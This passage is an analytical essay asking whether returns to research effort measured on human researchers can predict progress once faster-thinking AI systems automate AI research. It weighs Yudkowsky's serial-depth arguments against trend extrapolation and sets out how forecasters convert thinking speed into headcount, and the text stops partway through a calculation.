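# Can the returns to faster-thinking AI researchers be inferred from human research?

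## How research effort is counted and why thinking speed never varied

Economists have been estimating for several decades how much faster a technology improves when more people work on it. AI companies are now handing a growing share of their own research to AI systems, and forecasters use the economists' equation and the same kind of data to estimate how quickly AI would improve if AI systems did all of that research. But the data describe human researchers. A field may employ ten times as many of them as it did in 1970, but each thinks about as fast as researchers did then. AI researchers could outnumber human ones and also think many times faster, and it is not obvious that estimates based on human research can show how much the extra speed would help.

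Suppose a laboratory can have either ten ordinary researchers or one who thinks ten times as fast, and its problem would take one ordinary researcher ten months. Six of those months are work that can be divided, such as checking separate cases or writing independent pieces of code. The other four are a chain of steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. Ten ordinary researchers can finish the divisible work in 0.6 months, but the chain still takes four, so they need at least 4.6 months in total. The fast researcher finishes everything in one month. For this problem, the fast researcher is more useful than any number of ordinary ones, because even a thousand people would need four months for the chain.

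The answer reverses if the ten months are ten separate experiments that each need someone at the bench for a month. Ten people could finish them in one month, while a fast thinker whose hands move at normal speed would need nearly ten months. If the work is all thinking and can be divided perfectly, the two choices are equally good.

Parallel work is work that several researchers can do at the same time. Serial work has to happen in order, and a project's serial depth is the number of steps that must follow one another. Calendar time is ordinary clock time, while subjective time is the amount of thinking a researcher gets through. Every human has a thinking speed of 1, and a researcher with a speed of 10 would have ten subjective months in each calendar month. Adding colleagues increases a team's total subjective time, but each human member still gets only one subjective month per calendar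 month.

Manufacturing has less of this problem, because twice the workers and machines can make at least twice the goods by repeating the same work. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Trammell (2026) points out that two research teams doing the same work produce only one idea. He also imagines trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers, with today's tools, could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

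Computer designers faced the same problem in the 1960s, when many hoped to get past the limits of single processors by linking many together. Amdahl (1967) replied that about 40 percent of the instructions in ordinary production runs were data-management housekeeping, which appeared to be sequential. Even if some of this overhead could be trimmed, it would limit total throughput to five to seven times the sequential rate. He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing was "wasted unless it is accompanied by achievements in sequential processing rates" of nearly the same size. The general point, now called Amdahl's law, is that the part of a job you cannot speed up limits how much faster the whole job can go, however much you speed up the rest. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science. If AI does 40 percent of the work ninety times faster, the whole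 gets done only about 65 percent faster, and an infinitely fast AI would barely improve on that.

The law applies to both of the laboratory's options, but a bigger team is limited by the thinking that must be done in sequence, while a faster thinker is limited by all the work other than thinking.

### The standard equation

None of this appears in the equation that forecasters use. The economist Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies, and, as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, recount, others have since fitted it to particular technologies:

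dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × N^λ

A is the level of the technology. For AI software it usually means efficiency, so A doubles when a new method reaches the same performance with half the computing power. The left-hand side is the progress per unit of calendar time. N is the number of researchers at work, and θ is a constant that sets the scale.

The parallelization exponent, λ (lambda), measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. If it is 0.5, doubling them makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, and a laboratory must quadruple its staff to double its pace. Economists call these diminishing returns "stepping on toes".

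The difficulty exponent, β (beta), governs how quickly the problems get harder. Dividing both sides by A gives the technology's growth rate, θ × N^λ / A^β. If β is zero, a team of constant size keeps the technology growing by the same percentage forever. If β is 1, each doubling of the technology halves the growth rate the same team can achieve. Many older growth models assumed that β was zero. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) tested that assumption in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* and found that it fit the data poorly. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth per unit of effort had fallen by a factor of 41.

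The two exponents combine into one number. Suppose the technology grows at a steady percentage rate. Then N^λ must be rising exactly as fast as A^β, or the growth rate would drift. Write g_A for the growth rate of the technology and g_N for that of the research workforce, and the condition becomes λ × g_N = β × g_A. Rearranged:

g_A / g_N = λ / β = r

This is r, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of the workforce. Two growth rates are enough to estimate it, without knowing λ or β separately.

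Forecasters care about r because it determines whether progress speeds up when AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can then run twice as many AI researchers, so N rises in proportion to A. Substituting this into the equation makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises with A if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is above 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a toy example. One AI writes a paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so the first doubling takes two months. The same chips can then run two AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two AIs need a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. If it takes six, they need three months, and progress is slowing down.

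### Current estimates for AI research

The most widely used figures come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They measured research input by the number of papers published each year in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language modelling, and output by the average yearly gain in the efficiency of each field's software. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) put the resulting central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent intervals are very wide. The interval for language models is about 1.07 to 3.21, and those for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both include 1.

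Chan and colleagues average the exponents across the three fields, getting 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. They calculate that these averages, taken at face value, imply that each doubling of software quality would take 76 percent as long as the one before. With an initial doubling time of four and a half months, the pace of progress would be ten times today's after about 17 months.

Other measures of research input give lower values of r. Ho and Whitfill also tried one built from OpenAI's staff and computing power between 2022 and 2025, and its growth implies an r of about 0.96. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that algorithmic efficiency and total research effort have both been tripling every year, which makes r exactly 1. They call this rough because nobody outside the companies knows how spending divides between staff, experiments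 and AI labour, and because the AI labour has recently been growing very fast. None of these values isolates the returns to thinking, since computing power for experiments grew alongside the workforce. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if that computing power stopped growing, the relevant r could be a third of their estimates, which would put all of them below 1.

So r is somewhere in the neighbourhood of the threshold, and I doubt anyone can honestly say which side.

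A laboratory choosing between ten researchers and one fast one can't rely on r, because what ten researchers are worth at a given moment depends on λ, and the same r can come from a large or a small λ if β changes to match. Estimates of λ vary widely. At a λ of 1.40, ten times the researchers make progress 25 times as fast, which would mean that each researcher becomes more productive as others are added. Ho and Whitfill concede that an exponent above 1 is unrealistic, and attribute it to data too thin to pin down either exponent by itself. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of AI automation, instead takes a λ of about 0.4 from work on the chess program Stockfish, where the data are much better. With that λ, ten times the researchers make progress only 2.5 times as fast.

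### What the headcount leaves out

N is nearly always a stand-in for a count of people. Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. For Stockfish, Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the number of tests run on proposed changes to the program.

| Estimate | What stands in for research input | r |
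|---|---|---|
| US economy, Bloom and colleagues, as quoted by Epoch AI | Research spending divided by a high-skilled wage | 0.32 |
| Stockfish, Epoch AI | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
| Three fields of AI, Ho and Whitfill | Published papers | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| OpenAI 2022–2025, from growth rates in Ho and Whitfill | Staff and computing power, weighted by spending | about 0.96 |
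| AI companies, Cunningham and colleagues | Staff and computing power, weighted by spending | about 1 |

These stand-ins for research input have well-known faults. Erdil and colleagues mention that ideas spill over from neighbouring fields, that a field's boundaries can be drawn too narrowly or too widely, and that research budgets can raise researchers' pay instead of their number. They add that often no measure of input fits the record significantly better than the assumption that research input makes no difference.

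Their list of faults does not include thinking speed, and leaving it out did no harm for their purpose. Adding a speed term with its own exponent would not change the equation's fit, because every researcher in every year of the data had a speed of 1, and 1 raised to any power is 1. The term would be absorbed into θ. The equation therefore fits human history equally well whether a tenfold rise in speed is worth three researchers or three thousand.

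Differences in working hours are the closest human equivalent to differences in thinking speed. Someone who works sixty hours a week fits more subjective time into a calendar week than someone who works forty, and will finish a chain of reasoning sooner. But each hour of thought still takes an hour, tiredness reduces the gain, and a week has only 168 hours, so even a person who never slept could work only 4.2 times as long as a forty-hour colleague. Studies that count full-time equivalents also treat long hours as extra researchers, which removes even this small variation from the data.

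Ability is an even poorer proxy for thinking speed. Speed here means getting through the same chain of thought, mistakes and dead ends included, in less time. A brilliant researcher who solves in a week what takes a colleague a year has usually taken a shorter route, or one the colleague would never have found, rather than thought fifty times as fast. Chan and colleagues allow that even a very large number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius, but that concerns the quality of thought more than its pace. People presumably differ somewhat in raw quickness too, but nobody is ten times as quick as the average professional. The average over a field of thousands also hardly changes from one decade to the next, so a historical record of thinking speed would show almost no variation, even if somebody had kept one.

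Unlike human researchers, AI systems can vary widely in thinking speed. A company can run many copies of a trained model at once, and Forethought estimated in 2025 that the computing power needed to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. Its forecast of many millions of copies within a few years assumed that gains in efficiency would go into running more copies. They could instead go into running faster copies, though this usually reduces total output somewhat. Copies can also work all 168 hours of the week, which no human can.

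Words per second are a poor measure of thinking speed. Forethought considers the possibility that the first AI systems able to do all of AI research would need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million of them would then do the work of a few thousand people, and each would have a thinking speed far below 1 even if it produced text quickly.

Adding up AI labour can easily obscure the difference between having more researchers and having faster ones. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that a day of a human researcher's work corresponds to about 500,000. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a daily amount of work equal to that of 20 million human researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Twenty million AI researchers at human speed could do that much work, and so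 could two million at ten times human speed. Using 20 million as N gives the same forecast for both workforces, although the faster one would finish a long chain of reasoning in a tenth of the time.

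## The view that faster researchers would outrun the historical trend

Some writers expect thinking speed, which the historical records don't measure, to matter more than anything they do. The best-known argument for this is in Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit he co-founded to study advanced AI and its risks. His main example is Moore's law, the tendency of computer chips to double in power about every eighteen months. People usually plot this trend against calendar time, but chips improve because engineers work on them, and the engineers who produced the trend all thought at human speed. Yudkowsky argues that faster engineers should improve chips faster than the old trend.

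He supports this with an extreme case. Nerve cells fire at most about 200 times a second, and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so he thinks physics would allow a mind to run a million times faster than a human one. At that speed, a year's thinking would take 31 seconds, and the time from Socrates's birth to Turing's death would pass in about 21 hours. It is hard to believe that a civilisation of such minds would still need eighteen months to produce its next generation of chips. But the example shows only the direction of the effect, not its size, since a civilisation that needed seventeen months would also beat the trend.

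### Moore's law with faster engineers

Yudkowsky works out a deliberately naive version of this view, in which the engineers are software running on the chips they design, so their speed doubles whenever chip speed does. The first doubling takes eighteen months. The engineers then think at twice human speed, so the next eighteen subjective months of work take nine calendar months, and the doubling after that takes four and a half. The times add up to 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months, at which point computing speed would be infinite.

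The same reasoning gives a differential equation. Let t be calendar time, y the subjective time the engineers have had since the start, and s their thinking speed. If s grows exponentially with subjective time, and subjective time passes at the rate s, then

dy/dt = s = e^y

The solution is y = −ln(1 − t), so thinking speed s equals 1/(1 − t). The unit of time is about 26 months, which is how long something that doubles every eighteen months takes to grow by a factor of e, or 2.72. Thinking speed reaches 2 after 13 months and 10 after 23, and becomes infinite at 26. This is ten months sooner than in the stepwise version because the engineers benefit from each small improvement immediately instead of waiting for a full doubling.

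Yudkowsky had derived the equation five years earlier in a blog post, *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008). The post points out that the historical record fits two laws equally well: chips could be improving exponentially with calendar time, or with the subjective time that engineers spend thinking, experimenting and building. Engineers have so far all thought at human speed, which makes the two kinds of time equal, so no existing measurement can separate the laws. Yudkowsky prefers the subjective one because engineers' thinking, rather than the passage of calendar time, causes progress.

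The equation depends on generous assumptions. In the 2008 version, the engineers also have robotic hands and sensors that speed up along with them, and the rest of the economy, including customers and investors, runs on the same chips. The scenario therefore describes a whole civilisation running faster, including its laboratories and factories, rather than fast thinkers in an otherwise ordinary world.

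The extrapolation also ignores the growth of the workforce, though correcting for this changes little. Bloom and colleagues found an 18-fold rise in chip research. Spread over about twenty doublings, that is roughly 15 percent more effort for each one. Suppose the workforce stopped growing, twice as many people would make progress twice as fast, and extra speed was worth as much as the same proportion of extra people. Each doubling would then take 15 percent more subjective time than the last. In calendar time, the doublings would take 18 months, a little over 10, then 6, and so on, for a total of about 42 months instead of 36. If extra people speed up progress by less than this assumes, the past increase in difficulty was smaller, and so is the correction.

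Yudkowsky treats the 36-month calculation as a hint that research should go much faster if researchers can use its results to speed up their own thinking. He doesn't offer it as a forecast. Nothing can compute infinitely fast, and he called the 2008 scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic". For the old trend to continue, chips would have to become much harder to improve just as AI systems took over the work. If the engineers thought 64 times as fast as humans, even ten subjective years without progress on chips would last only about eight weeks in calendar time.

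By 2013 he also no longer expected better chips to be the main route to an explosion of machine intelligence. He expected most of the gains to come from better algorithms, and thought an AI would spread onto existing hardware before waiting for anyone to build new chip factories. The speed at which a single processor performs sequential steps had hardly risen since 2004. He still thought that very fast thinking would arrive at some point, since existing processors already performed such steps far faster than nerve cells.

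### Serial causal depth

The equation gives no reason to prefer one fast engineer to several ordinary ones. Yudkowsky bases that preference on what he calls "serial causal depth". Engineers could not have invented jet planes at the same time as the internal combustion engine, and nobody could have invented the transistor before learning about electricity. He thinks the eleventh century is separated from the twenty-first mostly by a long series of discoveries like these, which a larger population would have struggled to make all at once.

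Nerve cells fire only about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does within a second can involve at most about a hundred successive steps, no matter how many cells take part. Yudkowsky estimates that a 2013 processor could perform about 100 trillion successive steps in a day.

Yudkowsky cites Intel's hiring as evidence that research depends on such sequences. Intel had not doubled its research staff to produce new generations of chips twice as fast. It spent about 17 percent of its sales on research, so doubling would have been hard but possible. Yudkowsky infers that Intel expected its largest gains from discoveries that could only be made after the current ones.

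Intel might have other reasons not to hire more engineers. A company stops hiring when another engineer would cost more than the profit from having chips sooner. If new staff would largely duplicate their colleagues' work, Intel could sensibly not hire them even if all the work could be done in parallel. Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft of the report, suggested that Intel might also be waiting to build on discoveries made elsewhere.

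Yudkowsky also cites the programmers' saying that nine women can't have a baby in one month. The saying illustrates serial work, but it doesn't support the case for faster thinking, because a pregnancy would last nine months however fast the mother thought. His observation that science seems to gain much more from an extra decade than from extra scientists has the same weakness. A decade gives scientists ten years of experiments and construction as well as ten years of thought, while faster thinking would supply only the thought. Even if history shows that some steps had to wait for others, it doesn't follow that they were waiting for someone to think.

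His comparison with computer processors avoids this difficulty because it involves only computation. A processor ten times as fast can do the work of ten ordinary ones by taking a step of each job in turn, but ten ordinary processors can't always match the fast one, because, like ten ordinary researchers, they can't shorten a chain of dependent steps. So for pure thought, speed should be at least as good as the same total amount of thinking spread over more researchers, and sometimes much better. Ten people may still have ten different ideas where one fast thinker keeps returning to the same one, though ten copies of a single AI model would have less of this advantage.

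Yudkowsky sums up his view of what makes minds productive in an informal ranking:

quantity < (size, speed) < quality

Quantity is the number of minds, size is the size of each brain, and quality is how well designed the mind is. He ranks size above quantity because he suspects that, on many problems, having four times as many researchers would help less than having researchers with brains four times as large, though he admits this is hand-waving. He illustrates quality with chimpanzees, arguing that no number of them could match a human's intellectual work. He adds in *Sustained Strong Recursion* that a chimpanzee could not do in four years what a human can do in one.

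He also describes a chess game that Garry Kasparov played over the Internet in 1999 against a team of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after four months. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign of how poorly human brains work in combination, although he later noted that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which weakens the evidence.

The two examples show that a better mind can beat many weaker minds, or one weaker mind with more time, but neither includes anyone who thinks faster than a human. The case for ranking speed above quantity therefore rests on serial depth and the comparison with processors.

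### The dispute over method

Other forecasters have preferred to extend the trends they can measure. In 2001 Yudkowsky met the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose graph showed $1,000 computers matching one human brain, then a thousand, then a billion, all along the same historical curve. Yudkowsky asked whether it made sense to extend the curve past the point where there were minds with a billion times as much computing power as a human brain. He recalls Kurzweil replying that superintelligent machines were what would keep the trend going, and that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as the machines got better at improving them. A series on the same question on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) also takes Moore's law, with growth of about 60 percent a year, as the best historical analogy for machine intelligence.

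Kurzweil was answering on the spot, and Yudkowsky warns against treating the reply as his settled view. But the reply depends on a large coincidence. If each doubling of chip power has needed about 15 percent more research effort than the one before, that increase would have to jump to about 100 percent, just as machines took over the research, to keep the doubling time at eighteen months while researchers doubled in speed. The old trend could continue more easily if something other than thought limited progress, such as the time needed to build a factory, but Kurzweil didn't argue that.

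The economist Robin Hanson has defended measured trends more carefully, by appeal to what psychologists call the outside view. People who imagine their Christmas shopping in detail predict that they will finish too early, and would do better to ask when they finished last year. Hanson applies the same approach to economic growth. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he argues that history is reasonably seen as a series of abrupt transitions. According to a summary by the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes nanotechnology, agriculture raised the growth rate of total output about 250-fold and industry raised it about 60-fold. Hanson's guess was that another jump of this kind would cut the time in which the world economy doubles from fifteen years to between a week and a month. (Dividing fifteen years by those two factors gives three weeks to three months.)

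Hanson's forecast is bold, but it doesn't depend on a new theory of thinking speed. He imagines an economy of "ems", software copies of scanned human brains, in which a new computer becomes a skilled worker as soon as someone copies a mind onto it. Growth speeds up because the number of workers can grow so quickly. Yudkowsky objected that this leaves out faster, larger and better-designed minds, so the forecast must be too low. Hanson replied that every formal model has to leave out important factors, and that omitting one doesn't mean the modeler considers it negligible.

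Hanson objects more generally that new theoretical quantities are easy to invent. He wants them shown to be useful on familiar cases before anyone relies on them for unfamiliar ones. Anyone can count the transistors on a chip, but nobody has directly measured how hard chips are to improve or how knowledge grows with subjective time.

Yudkowsky answers with the Lucas critique, which Robert Lucas published in 1976. Economists had found that unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher, but they had observed this while the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, was trying to moderate inflation. When it stopped trying to moderate inflation so that it could reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect continuing inflation, and the relationship shifted. Lucas concluded that a pattern observed under one policy may not hold under another, and that forecasters need to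 model the causes of such patterns. Yudkowsky sees Moore's law as a pattern of this kind, observed while all engineers thought at the same speed.

He adds that the outside view gives no single answer, because people choose different past cases to compare. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose economic transitions, and an online commenter chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, which by the commenter's count had never come true. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis".

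The Lucas critique is a good reason to distrust the old trend once thinking speed changes, but it also applies to Yudkowsky's extrapolation. The rate of eighteen subjective months per doubling comes from a period when every month of thought came with a month of laboratory and factory time. If only the thinking speeds up, researchers get less laboratory and factory time per month of thought, and a doubling may no longer take eighteen subjective months.

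### Engineers who already used computers

Tim Tyler, a writer on evolution and machine intelligence, argues in *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that Moore's law was the work of engineers together with their culture, machines and software, all of which were improving except the engineers' biology. This refutes the idea that eighteen months per doubling is a fixed property of human thought. It also exposes a gap in the equation, because human engineers had computers that became faster, relative to their own thinking, with every generation. Engineers running on those same chips would lose that advantage, since a simulation that finished in half the time would still feel as long to them. If faster tools did much to keep Moore's law going, the sped-up engineers would need more than eighteen subjective months for each doubling. But the objection doesn't refute the direction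 of Yudkowsky's prediction. Computers sped up calculation and drawing, while the engineers still thought about the results at normal human speed. Given the same tools, faster thinkers should finish no later, and they would finish sooner wherever human thinking had been holding up the work.

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky guessed that giving Intel's engineers computers from 1998 or from 2018 would change the doubling time by only about a month. Jed, a commenter who had worked at Intel, disagreed. He said that designers relied on heavy physical simulations, and that design cycles would shorten almost in proportion to the increase in computing power. Computers from ten years in the future, he thought, could make those cycles hundreds of times faster. He was less sure about manufacturing processes, which needed many physical experiments, and assumed no gain there. Yudkowsky conceded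 that he had not known how much the engineers depended on simulation. Jed's account is one engineer's judgement, but it suggests that at least part of chip design was limited more by computing power than by the engineers' thinking.

Tools now do far more of the work. The Center for AI Safety's *Examples of AI Improving AI* includes AI systems designing chip circuits that people used to design. Clark (2026) writes in *Automating AI Research* that AI can already automate a major part of AI research and speed up everyone who works on it. Tyler's essay on companies describes them as self-improving systems that can replace human brains one at a time through automation. The most recent records of AI research therefore come from people whose tools have been improving quickly, which a simple headcount will also miss.

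### Laboratories that close overnight

Yudkowsky takes laboratories' opening hours as evidence that thinking speed limits research. When a laboratory closes overnight so that its researchers can sleep, its instruments sit idle. He infers that the researchers' thinking limits the work more than the instruments do, and that researchers who needed no sleep would speed it up. Since most laboratories close overnight, he concludes that instruments are not the limit in most areas of research.

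He acknowledges exceptions. Particle physicists and astronomers schedule every minute on their accelerators and space telescopes, and he thinks doubling the speed of all astronomers might only make them more frustrated about telescope time. He thinks theoretical mathematics is at the other extreme, with almost nothing except the speed of thought limiting progress.

Opening hours are weaker evidence than he suggests. Cells go on growing in an incubator after the staff leave, and many laboratories run long measurements through the night, so an empty building doesn't always mean idle equipment. Where equipment does stand idle, the amount of idle time limits how much extra speed can help. If a laboratory uses an instrument for eight hours a day, researchers three times as fast would keep it busy around the clock. Any faster, and they would have to wait for it, unless they could buy more instruments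 or find more work that doesn't need them. An instrument used for one hour a day leaves room for a 24-fold increase. Idle equipment is therefore evidence that many laboratories would benefit from modestly faster researchers, but not that they could make full use of researchers a hundred or a million times as fast.

Yudkowsky replies that slow equipment could be made faster. People have had little reason to build instruments much faster than their own thinking, and investment would shift to improving instruments if they became the bottleneck. He concedes that building instruments takes much longer than rewriting an algorithm, so fast thinkers could wait a long time subjectively, but he expects the wait to be fairly short in calendar time. He compares a fast AI to an entire civilisation locked in a box with a slow Internet connection, and argues that such a civilisation would put great effort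 into getting better tools.

As one shortcut, Yudkowsky proposed working out the shapes of proteins by thought alone. He expected this to lead very soon to molecular nanotechnology, the building of machines from individual molecules. DeepMind's AlphaFold system largely solved the prediction of single proteins' shapes in 2020, but molecular nanotechnology has not followed. This doesn't directly test his claim, because he was picturing a superintelligence that could exploit the result. But it does show that solving a problem by computation can leave a lot of physical work to do.

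AI laboratories look more like observatories than like the laboratories that close. Their chips are so expensive that companies run them day and night, and a researcher can start an experiment in the evening and read the results in the morning. By Yudkowsky's test, computing power would limit research, including through the long training runs that other forecasters emphasise, and faster thinkers would spend much of their time waiting for chips.

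But a full schedule is only weak evidence that a shortage of chips is limiting research, because a company would keep expensive chips busy whatever the limit was. If many of the experiments are badly chosen, choosing better ones could improve research a lot without more chips. Yudkowsky similarly argues that smarter physicists might ask better questions or get more out of existing data. Speed is different from intelligence, but a researcher who thinks ten times as fast can put ten times as much thought into choosing the next experiment while the previous one is running. The benefit depends on how many experiments a little more thought would have made unnecessary, which nobody can tell from the hours the chips are running.

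## The view that speed can be counted as extra research labour

Most forecasters still want to use the records of human research even though AI researchers may think much faster, so they usually convert speed into headcount. If a researcher who thinks ten times as fast is worth fifty ordinary ones, a laboratory with a hundred of these faster researchers can be entered into the standard equation as if it employed five thousand people, and estimates from human data then apply to it. Forecasters have to assume how many ordinary researchers a faster one is worth, because this can't be estimated from those records.

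### The exchange rate

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, treats hiring more people as equivalent to speeding up the existing staff. In an online discussion, he guessed that the quality-adjusted workforce improving language models was doubling every year. Because extra people partly duplicate each other's work, he raised 2 to the power of 0.7 and got 1.6. By this estimate, a year of hiring helps as much as making every existing employee work 1.6 times as fast. He could have reached the same results by counting ordinary employees, but he preferred to count sped-up ones because companies really can speed up AI researchers.

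The formula behind this is

effective labour = s × N^λ

where s is thinking speed and N is headcount. Only headcount gets the parallelization exponent, because a laboratory in which everything ran twice as fast, equipment included, would do exactly twice as much in a calendar month. Nobody needs data to know that.

When only the researchers speed up, their equipment holds them back, so a second formula is needed to weight labour against computing power. Greenblatt guessed that researchers with a tenth of the computing power would work about 2.5 times more slowly. This gives computing power an exponent of 0.4, since 10^0.4 is about 2.5, and he assigned the remaining 0.6 to labour. Doubling everyone's thinking speed would then make progress about 1.5 times as fast. Making the exponents add up to 1 assumes, roughly, that doubling the number of chips helps experiments as much as doubling their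 speed.

Within effective labour, λ alone sets the exchange rate. N ordinary researchers match one researcher whose speed is N^λ, which gives the following equivalents for three values of λ that came up in the discussion:

| | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.55 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up worth as much as 50 times the workers | 4.8 | 8.6 | 15 |
| Speed at which 100 researchers match 1,000 ordinary ones | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
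| Speed at which one researcher matches 1,000 ordinary ones | 16 | 45 | 126 |
| Ordinary researchers needed to match one at ten times the speed | 316 | 66 | 27 |

If the formula is right, anyone who thinks that large research teams waste most of their effort, and therefore that λ is low, should expect a lot from faster researchers. One researcher who is ten times as fast would provide twice as much effective labour as ten ordinary researchers at a λ of 0.7, and four times as much at 0.4.

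None of the three values comes from a measurement of AI research. Greenblatt took 0.7 from an earlier model of AI progress by Tom Davidson, now at the research organisation Forethought. Davidson replied that he would now choose about 0.4, but that there was very little evidence to determine the number. He also believed that Tamay Besiroglu, one of the economists who surveyed methods for estimating research returns, saw some evidence for values as low as 0.2.

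Greenblatt found this implausible. At 0.4, a thousand researchers of average skill at OpenAI would achieve no more than one average researcher working at 16 times the normal speed, and at 0.2, 4 times the normal speed would be enough. For a comparison that goes down to a single person, he put 0.4 at about the 15th percentile of his range. For smaller changes, such as replacing a thousand researchers with a hundred who work 2.5 times as fast, he thought 0.4 was quite plausible and gave 0.55 as his median.

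His two reactions are hard to fit into a formula with one fixed λ. If 0.4 is right between 100 and 1,000 researchers but too low for the whole range, then λ must be higher in small teams. If it were 0.7 up to the first hundred researchers and 0.4 after that, one researcher would need to work about 63 times as fast to match a thousand, instead of about 16 times with a constant λ of 0.4. So the trade-off between speed and headcount for a modest speed-up may be a poor guide to the trade-off for an enormous one. And if a field can use only so many researchers, some speeds have no equivalent in headcount.

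Greenblatt also suspected that he and Davidson were discussing different quantities. His λ compares parallel with serial labour, while Davidson's 0.4 might also have included the slowdown from limited computing power. The exchange never settled this, and the difference is large. If labour has an exponent of 0.5 relative to computing power, and 0.4 is the combined figure, then λ itself is 0.8. One researcher would then need to work about 250 times as fast to match a thousand. Estimating λ from how progress responds to hiring while computing power stays fixed risks mixing the same two effects.

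### Speed or copies on the same chips

An AI company with a fixed stock of chips usually has to give up copies to get speed. Greenblatt's formula handles this neatly. Suppose better software makes AI labour cheaper by a factor c, and each copy runs faster by a factor v. The chips now produce c times as much thinking in total, and since each copy does v times as much, the number of copies changes by c/v. Effective labour therefore changes by

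v × (c/v)^λ = c^λ × v^(1−λ)

Doubling the speed of each copy while halving the number of copies raises effective labour by 23 percent if λ is 0.7 and by 52 percent if λ is 0.4.

Greenblatt used the structure of language models to estimate roughly how much software progress will speed them up. A model passes its input through many layers in sequence, and shrinking the model removes some of them. He estimated that cutting the cost of running a model by some factor would speed it up by somewhat more than the cube root of that factor, so a model that costs an eighth as much would run about twice as fast. He also guessed that a twofold gain in algorithmic efficiency is about as hard to find as a 2.4-fold cut in running costs. With these guesses and a λ of 0.7, the formula gives effective labour that grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, with only an eighth of that growth (on a logarithmic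 scale) coming from speed. With a λ of 0.4, effective labour grows more slowly, as efficiency to the power of 0.75, but a third of the growth comes from speed.

On these numbers, ordinary software progress would mostly produce more AI researchers, with faster thinking as a secondary benefit. Errors in the exchange rate would then matter less to forecasts. But the estimate covers only the speed gained as a by-product of making models smaller. Greenblatt acknowledges that a company could gain more by focusing on speed.

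### Raising r to account for faster AIs

Forethought's forecasters convert in the opposite direction, counting everything in copies of an AI. In the simplest sense, software doubles when the same chips can run twice as many copies. In the Forethought report that describes AIs writing papers, Eth and Davidson extend this to better AIs by counting a gain in capability as one doubling if it adds as much "cognitive output" as doubling efficiency would. They treat speed similarly. Techniques such as quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, can make it produce text faster. They note that a system that did a month's thinking every day could speed up research considerably.

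They therefore raise their estimate of r, the returns to research effort, by up to a factor of two for techniques like these and for improvements made after a model's main training, and by perhaps another factor of two for capability. This puts r between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because their scenario assumes the stock of chips has stopped growing.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, made the adjustments one at a time. They began with Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision and multiplied or subtracted at each step:

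| What the step accounts for | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate, from the number of human researchers | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Improvements after training, some of which speed up thinking | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No larger scale of hardware offers fresh, easy discoveries | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder to find before full automation | 1.2 |

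They treat the final 1.2 as the median in a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The adjustments are large compared with the distance between 1.4 and the threshold of 1, so the conclusion depends on them at least as much as on the human data.

Some evidence supports doubling r for capability. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that doubling training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, and studies of how productivity varies among people suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden chose 2. They give no such estimate for speed alone, which is one of several factors included in the 1.45 by which they multiply r in the next step. They say only that speed "could be a big factor".

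Their other assumptions imply a definite value for it. They set λ at 0.6, so a researcher at twice the speed is worth 2^(1/0.6), or about 3.2, researchers at normal speed. A doubling of speed therefore counts as 1.7 doublings of software, and at a λ of 0.4 it would count as 2.5. When some of the progress consists of faster thinking, forecasters need λ as well as the two growth rates to estimate r, because the number of doublings depends on λ.

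### Thirty copies at thirty times the speed

Davidson and Houlden do separate speed from number when they estimate how much faster progress would become on the day AI takes over the research. They imagine a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Their simple economic model gives cognitive labour an exponent of 0.5, because they assume that labour accounts for half of software progress and computing power for experiments accounts for the rest. Only the number of copies is then subject to λ:

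- 30 times the researchers: 30^(0.5 × 0.6) = 2.8 times the rate of progress
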